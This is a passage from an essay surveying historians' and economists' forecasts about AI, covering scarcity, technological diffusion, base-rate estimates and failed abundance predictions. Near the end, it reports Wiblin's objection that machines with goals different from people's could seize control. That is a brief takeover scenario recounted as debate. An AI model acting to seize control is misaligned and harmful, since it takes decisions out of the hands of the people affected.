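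| Harari (2016, 2023) | None; he studies shared stories and information | Famine had become a manageable problem before current AI | AI could end the "human-dominated part" of history |
| Christian (2022) | Complexity and energy flow | Could go either way, from collapse to continued growth | |
| Mokyr (2025) | Useful knowledge | | Will last, because AI is "another tool" for research |
| Frey (2025) | Productivity and institutions | Growth could stall even with AI | AI is better at using existing knowledge than at making breakthroughs |
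| Turchin (2023) | Wages, inequality and competition for elite posts | AI could leave more graduates competing for too few elite posts | |
| Lepore (2026) | None | Abundance is a promise made by technology leaders | Rule by machines is a corporate project that people can still stop |
| Simon (2018) | None, since nobody can know the future | | |

None of the eight predicts that AI will end economic scarcity. On dominance, the sharpest disagreement is between Morris and Mokyr.

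### Is AI like a telescope?

Mokyr's confidence rests on his explanation of the Industrial Revolution, in which two kinds of useful knowledge, science and technology, kept improving each other. In his Nobel lecture, *The Past and Future of Innovation*, Mokyr (2025) gives examples in both directions. Evangelista Torricelli discovered atmospheric pressure in 1643, Otto von Guericke built a vacuum pump, and by 1707 Denis Papin had a model steam engine. Technology has also helped science. In 1830 Joseph Jackson Lister made a microscope lens with much less blur and false colour than earlier ones, which let biologists see bacteria clearly. X-ray crystallography has contributed to more than twenty Nobel Prizes.

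In the Nobel Prize's *Transcript from an interview with Joel Mokyr* (2025), Mokyr groups AI with the telescope through which Galileo saw the moons of Jupiter. He hopes AI will help people find ways to cope with climate change, but promises only "a chance".

Pessimists such as the economist Robert Gordon reply that inventors have already made the easiest discoveries. One of Mokyr's slides shows some evidence for this from medicine, where Jack Scannell and colleagues found that the number of new drugs per billion dollars of research had halved about every nine years since 1950. Mokyr answers that science keeps providing better tools for making harder discoveries, and that there is more and more to discover. He cites Google DeepMind's GNoME, an AI system that proposed 2.2 million new crystal structures. But the chemists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri examined its results and found little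 evidence of compounds that were new, credible and useful. AI has made it easier to produce candidates, but whether that makes up for the rising cost of discovery is still an open question.

The comparison with a telescope also holds only if people continue to decide what AI is used to study. Mokyr himself says people are slow to recognise how radical a new invention is. When he bought his first IBM computer in the early 1980s, he found it a convenient word processor and had no idea he would one day watch films on a computer. If this is typical, he may also be underestimating AI when he describes it as a research tool.

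His main worry is politics, and his optimism about the technology doesn't extend to how people will use it. Aventine's *Newsletter / Issue No. 49* (2025) notes that AI is not among the three threats to humanity that concern him most. In his lecture he says that institutions have usually adapted to new technology, but slowly, and he compares sudden technological change to the shocks that cause mass extinctions. He also asks who will control AI.

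### The turkey and the historians

Morris thinks it is a mistake to expect the future to resemble the present. He illustrated this to 80,000 Hours with a story about a turkey, similar to one Bertrand Russell told about a chicken in 1912. Every morning the turkey fears that something terrible will happen, but it finds corn instead. After more than 300 days it decides that the farmyard is safe. That day is Thanksgiving, and the farmer cuts off its head. Morris recommends instead studying long trends and the forces that drive and disrupt them.

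Many of Morris's colleagues think historians should not forecast at all. Thucydides believed that knowledge of the past helps people understand what is coming. But in the nineteenth century, university historians began to define their profession by archival work and to look down on writers such as Voltaire and Adam Smith, who had proposed grand schemes of social evolution. Morris says the kindest response he gets from most professional historians is that his work interests the public but isn't really serious.

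He accepts some of their reasons. He agrees that historians have a poor record as advisers, citing experts who encouraged the invasion of Iraq. Extrapolations are also hard to test because there is no evidence about events that have not happened yet. He adds that colleagues tend to drop this objection when they like the adviser's politics.

The philosopher Karl Popper had a more basic objection. New knowledge changes the course of history, and nobody can predict future knowledge in detail without already having it. This objection applies strongly to AI, since anyone who knew exactly how a future system would work could start building it now. But it rules out only detailed forecasts. Even without knowing what a future technology will be, a historian can still say that it will probably take decades to spread.

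### Does following the trend help?

Following a trend avoids the mistake of expecting no change, but it can still miss what will end the trend. If the turkey had weighed itself every day, it would have seen its weight rise steadily and predicted a heavier turkey in December. The farmer, however, was feeding it so that it would be heavy enough to eat in November. To foresee this, the turkey needed to know why the farmer fed it, or what had happened to last year's turkeys. Morris calls trend-following a more deductive method, but a trend is also a summary of past observations.

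Morris's own scores for the West show how badly trends can mislead. Each row of the table extrapolates from the average growth rate over one period.

| Trend | Year predicted | Predicted score | Actual score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1000 BCE to 100 CE | 1100 | 79 | 31 |
| 1100 to 1800 | 1900 | 54 | 170 |
| 1800 to 1900 | 2000 | 572 | 906 |

The first forecast misses the fall of Rome and the second misses the Industrial Revolution. These were the changes a forecaster would most have wanted to know about. Allowing for acceleration would improve the later forecasts but make the first one worse.

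Forecasters also have to choose which trend will continue. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Morris, calculated that the world economy would become about thirty times larger in a century if it grew 3.5% a year, but about 22,000 times larger if that rate tripled, as it might in a new era. Both assumptions have some historical support.

Historical forecasts can work when conditions are better than they are for AI. In 2010 Turchin predicted in *Nature* that political instability in the United States would peak around 2020, and protests and riots did increase. One success could be luck, but he had studied many earlier societies in similar trouble, had an explanation for it, and was looking only ten years ahead. No earlier society built machines able to do most mental work, so forecasters of AI have no comparable cases to study. Morris concedes that if enough people guess about AI, some will be right,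 but says nobody can tell in advance which ones.

### Changes that seem to have no past

Simon argues that some expected changes cannot be understood as continuations of the past. Histories usually follow one subject, such as a nation or humanity, through stages of development. Women's suffrage fits this pattern because it extended rights that other people already had. Simon calls a change unprecedented if it creates something that had no earlier state to develop from. His main example is a machine that can outsmart people and design better machines.

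He complains that historians make such changes look familiar by finding precedents for them. They respond to robots by writing about medieval automata, and to climate change by debating whether humans began to transform the planet 250 or 11,000 years ago. That debate is little help to a government that must decide what to do now. Simon and Tamm (2021), in *Historical futures*, call futures of this kind "disconnective", and include Robin Hanson's copied minds among them. Simon (2024), in *Disconnective futures*, adds that historians usually make sense of change by telling a story, and that this no longer works for such futures.

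This is a useful warning against treating every new thing as an old one. But Simon says he is describing how people perceive the future, not what will happen, and people who perceive a change as unprecedented can be wrong. Current AI also developed from the past, since companies trained it on what people had written.

Simon's own solution also uses the past, since he suggests seeing history as a series of unprecedented changes in which new kinds of beings or societies replace earlier ones. This makes radical change easier to imagine, but historians would still have to decide which earlier changes belong in the series. Simon and Tamm also accept that people can compare disconnective futures with the past.

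Mint's opinion piece *The end of history as a guide* makes a bolder claim, that the past is becoming a less reliable guide because AI is improving exponentially. That argument undermines itself, because exponential improvement is a pattern people observed in the past and expect to continue.

### Choosing what to compare AI with

A historian's answer depends heavily on what they count. Suppose the question is whether a new era will begin in the next hundred years. Farming and industry each began one during the past 12,000 years. Two new eras in 120 centuries implies a chance of about 1.7% per century.

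Now count by growth instead of by time. On David Roodman's figures, world output was about 46,000 times larger in 2019 than in 10,000 BC, which is 15.5 doublings. Two new eras in 15.5 doublings is one for every 7.7. If output grows by 3.5% a year, it will double about five times in the next century, so the expected number of new eras is

5 ÷ 7.7 ≈ 0.64,

and the chance of at least one is

1 − e^(−0.64) ≈ 47%.

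Both calculations use the same two events. Counting by time means assuming that a century of stone-age life was as likely to produce a new era as a century of modern science. Counting by doublings, as Hanson does for his growth modes, means assuming that growth itself brings the next era closer. The second assumption seems more reasonable, but two cases are too few to confirm it.

A third approach is to compare AI with other technologies. In *Economic Transformations* (2005), Richard Lipsey, Kenneth Carlaw and Clifford Bekar list 24 general-purpose technologies, which spread through most of the economy and change how people do many different things. The list includes plant domestication, writing, printing, steam, electricity and the internet. None of them ended economic scarcity. When something has never happened in n attempts, a standard estimate of the chance that it will happen on the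 next one is 1 ÷ (n + 2), which here gives about 4%.

| What to count | Record | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Centuries since 10,000 BC | 2 new eras in 120 | Under 2% chance of a new era in the next century |
| Doublings of output since 10,000 BC | 2 new eras in 15.5 | 47% chance of a new era in the next century |
| General-purpose technologies | 0 of 24 ended economic scarcity | About 4% chance that the next one will |

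The last estimate is probably too high. Even the best technology leaves people with limited time, so the 24 cases are not really 24 attempts.

Comparisons about intelligence are harder to put into numbers. Mint's review compares AI with dogs, which can smell and hear better than people but have mostly stayed obedient. It also includes the obvious objection that AI improves much faster than any breed of dog. Henry Farrell and Shalizi have compared AI with markets and bureaucracies, and in *AI agents are self-enacting storybooks of human culture* they compare it with the Homeric epics. Singers assembled these anew at each performance from stock heroes, fights and phrases. AI agents can also act out what they assemble.

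Morris compares machines to a rival species and says that, going by the record of such competition, humanity as we know it is likely to be extinct "really quite soon". But he questions whether that record applies. Machines would not need food and might find new sources of energy, so he doubts they would have much reason to attack people. Wiblin objects that machines could still have different goals for the future than people do, and could seize control to achieve them.

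History cannot show whether AI is more like a telescope, an epic or a rival species. These differ in whether they have aims of their own, so the answer depends mainly on what AI systems are like, which researchers have to find out by studying them.

### Announcements that came too early

People have announced the end of scarcity several times before. Lepore traces today's promises to the technocracy movement of the early twentieth century. Its American leader, Howard Scott, wanted engineers to run the economy and replace money with a system of energy accounting. The movement later proposed a working week of four four-hour days, almost the same as Keynes's fifteen hours. It never explained convincingly how engineers would know what people wanted without prices, and it lost most of its support once Franklin Roosevelt's New Deal offered other help for the unemployed.

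In March 1964 a group that included the chemist Linus Pauling and the economist Gunnar Myrdal sent President Lyndon Johnson a memorandum called *The Triple Revolution*. It argued that computers combined with automatic machinery had created "almost unlimited productive capacity" and would need less and less human labour. The group expected that most people would no longer be able to live on wages, so it wanted the government to guarantee everyone an income. Instead, American unemployment fell from 5.2% in 1964 to 3.5% in 1969, and the number of people with jobs has more than doubled since.

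The memorandum blamed machines for unemployment that weak demand had caused. Unemployment fell as tax cuts and government spending increased demand. The memorandum also overestimated the machines, which could follow fixed instructions but could not drive a lorry or answer a customer's letter. The AI pioneer Herbert Simon made a similar mistake in 1965, when he predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man could do.

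In a 1954 speech to science writers, Lewis Strauss promised electricity "too cheap to meter" and said their children would know of famines only from history. His promise about electricity failed for a different reason, because nuclear fuel turned out to be cheap but power stations did not. Two reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, which began operating in 2023 and 2024, were about seven years late and cost more than $30 billion, over twice the original estimate. If fuel makes up a sixth of the cost of nuclear electricity, even free fuel would lower that cost by only a sixth.

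Some forecasts of abundance were partly right but wrong about the form it would take. Cowen (2026), in *Human Life in a Post-AGI World*, points out that much of the extra leisure Keynes expected came through longer retirement instead of shorter working weeks.

These failures are a good reason to distrust anyone who infers general abundance from one cheap input. They are weaker evidence about whether AI will succeed, because current systems can do many things that the machines of 1964 could not, and a prediction can fail many times before it comes true.

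### How long did steam and electricity take?

Even inventions that transformed the economy took a long time to do it. Urban's *History Lessons for the AI Revolution* dates Papin's pressure cooker, a forerunner of the steam engine, to 1679 and the first full-sized working locomotive to 1804. In 2004, the economic historian Nicholas Crafts estimated how much steam added to growth in output per worker in Britain.

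| Period | Steam's contribution to yearly growth (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.01 |
| 1800–1830 | 0.02 |
| 1830–1850 | 0.20 |
| 1850–1870 | 0.41 |
| 1870–1910 | 0.31 |

James Watt patented his improved engine in 1769, so its largest effect came about eighty or more years later. Early engines burned so much coal that many mill owners did better with water wheels. Steam became much cheaper only when engineers learned to use it safely at high pressure, which also made railways and steamships practical.

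Electricity was quicker. Thomas Edison opened his first public power stations in 1882. According to the economic historian Paul David, electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories at the end of the century, and productivity did not surge until the 1920s. In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned long overhead shafts, and belts carried the power down to each machine. At first, many owners replaced the engine with one big electric motor, which saved little. The larger gains came when each machine had its own motor. Owners could then arrange machines in the order of the work and stop one without stopping the rest, though this usually required a new building.

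People have adopted AI much faster than either of these. Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming found that by August 2024, less than two years after the release of ChatGPT, about 39% of American adults under 65 had used generative AI. The internet had reached about 20% after two years. AI could spread quickly because people already had computers, phones and internet connections.

But electricity took so long to spread mostly because factories had to be reorganised, and AI requires reorganisation too. Bick and his colleagues estimated that AI was helping with only 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours. Cowen expects people to spend years rebuilding almost every institution around AI. He describes a think tank that advertised for one person who, with AI agents, would do the work of a whole organisation. He doubts that AI will take forty years to spread, as electricity did in the United States,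 but he is sure it will take more than one or two because people are slow to change.

The comparison also depends on when AI is taken to have begun. Urban counts from Alan Turing's papers of 1948 and 1950, which would make AI already older than electric power was in the 1920s. Counting from the release of ChatGPT in late 2022 makes it about four years old. If AI's largest effects on productivity took half as long to begin as electricity's did, counting from that later date, they would begin in the early 2040s.
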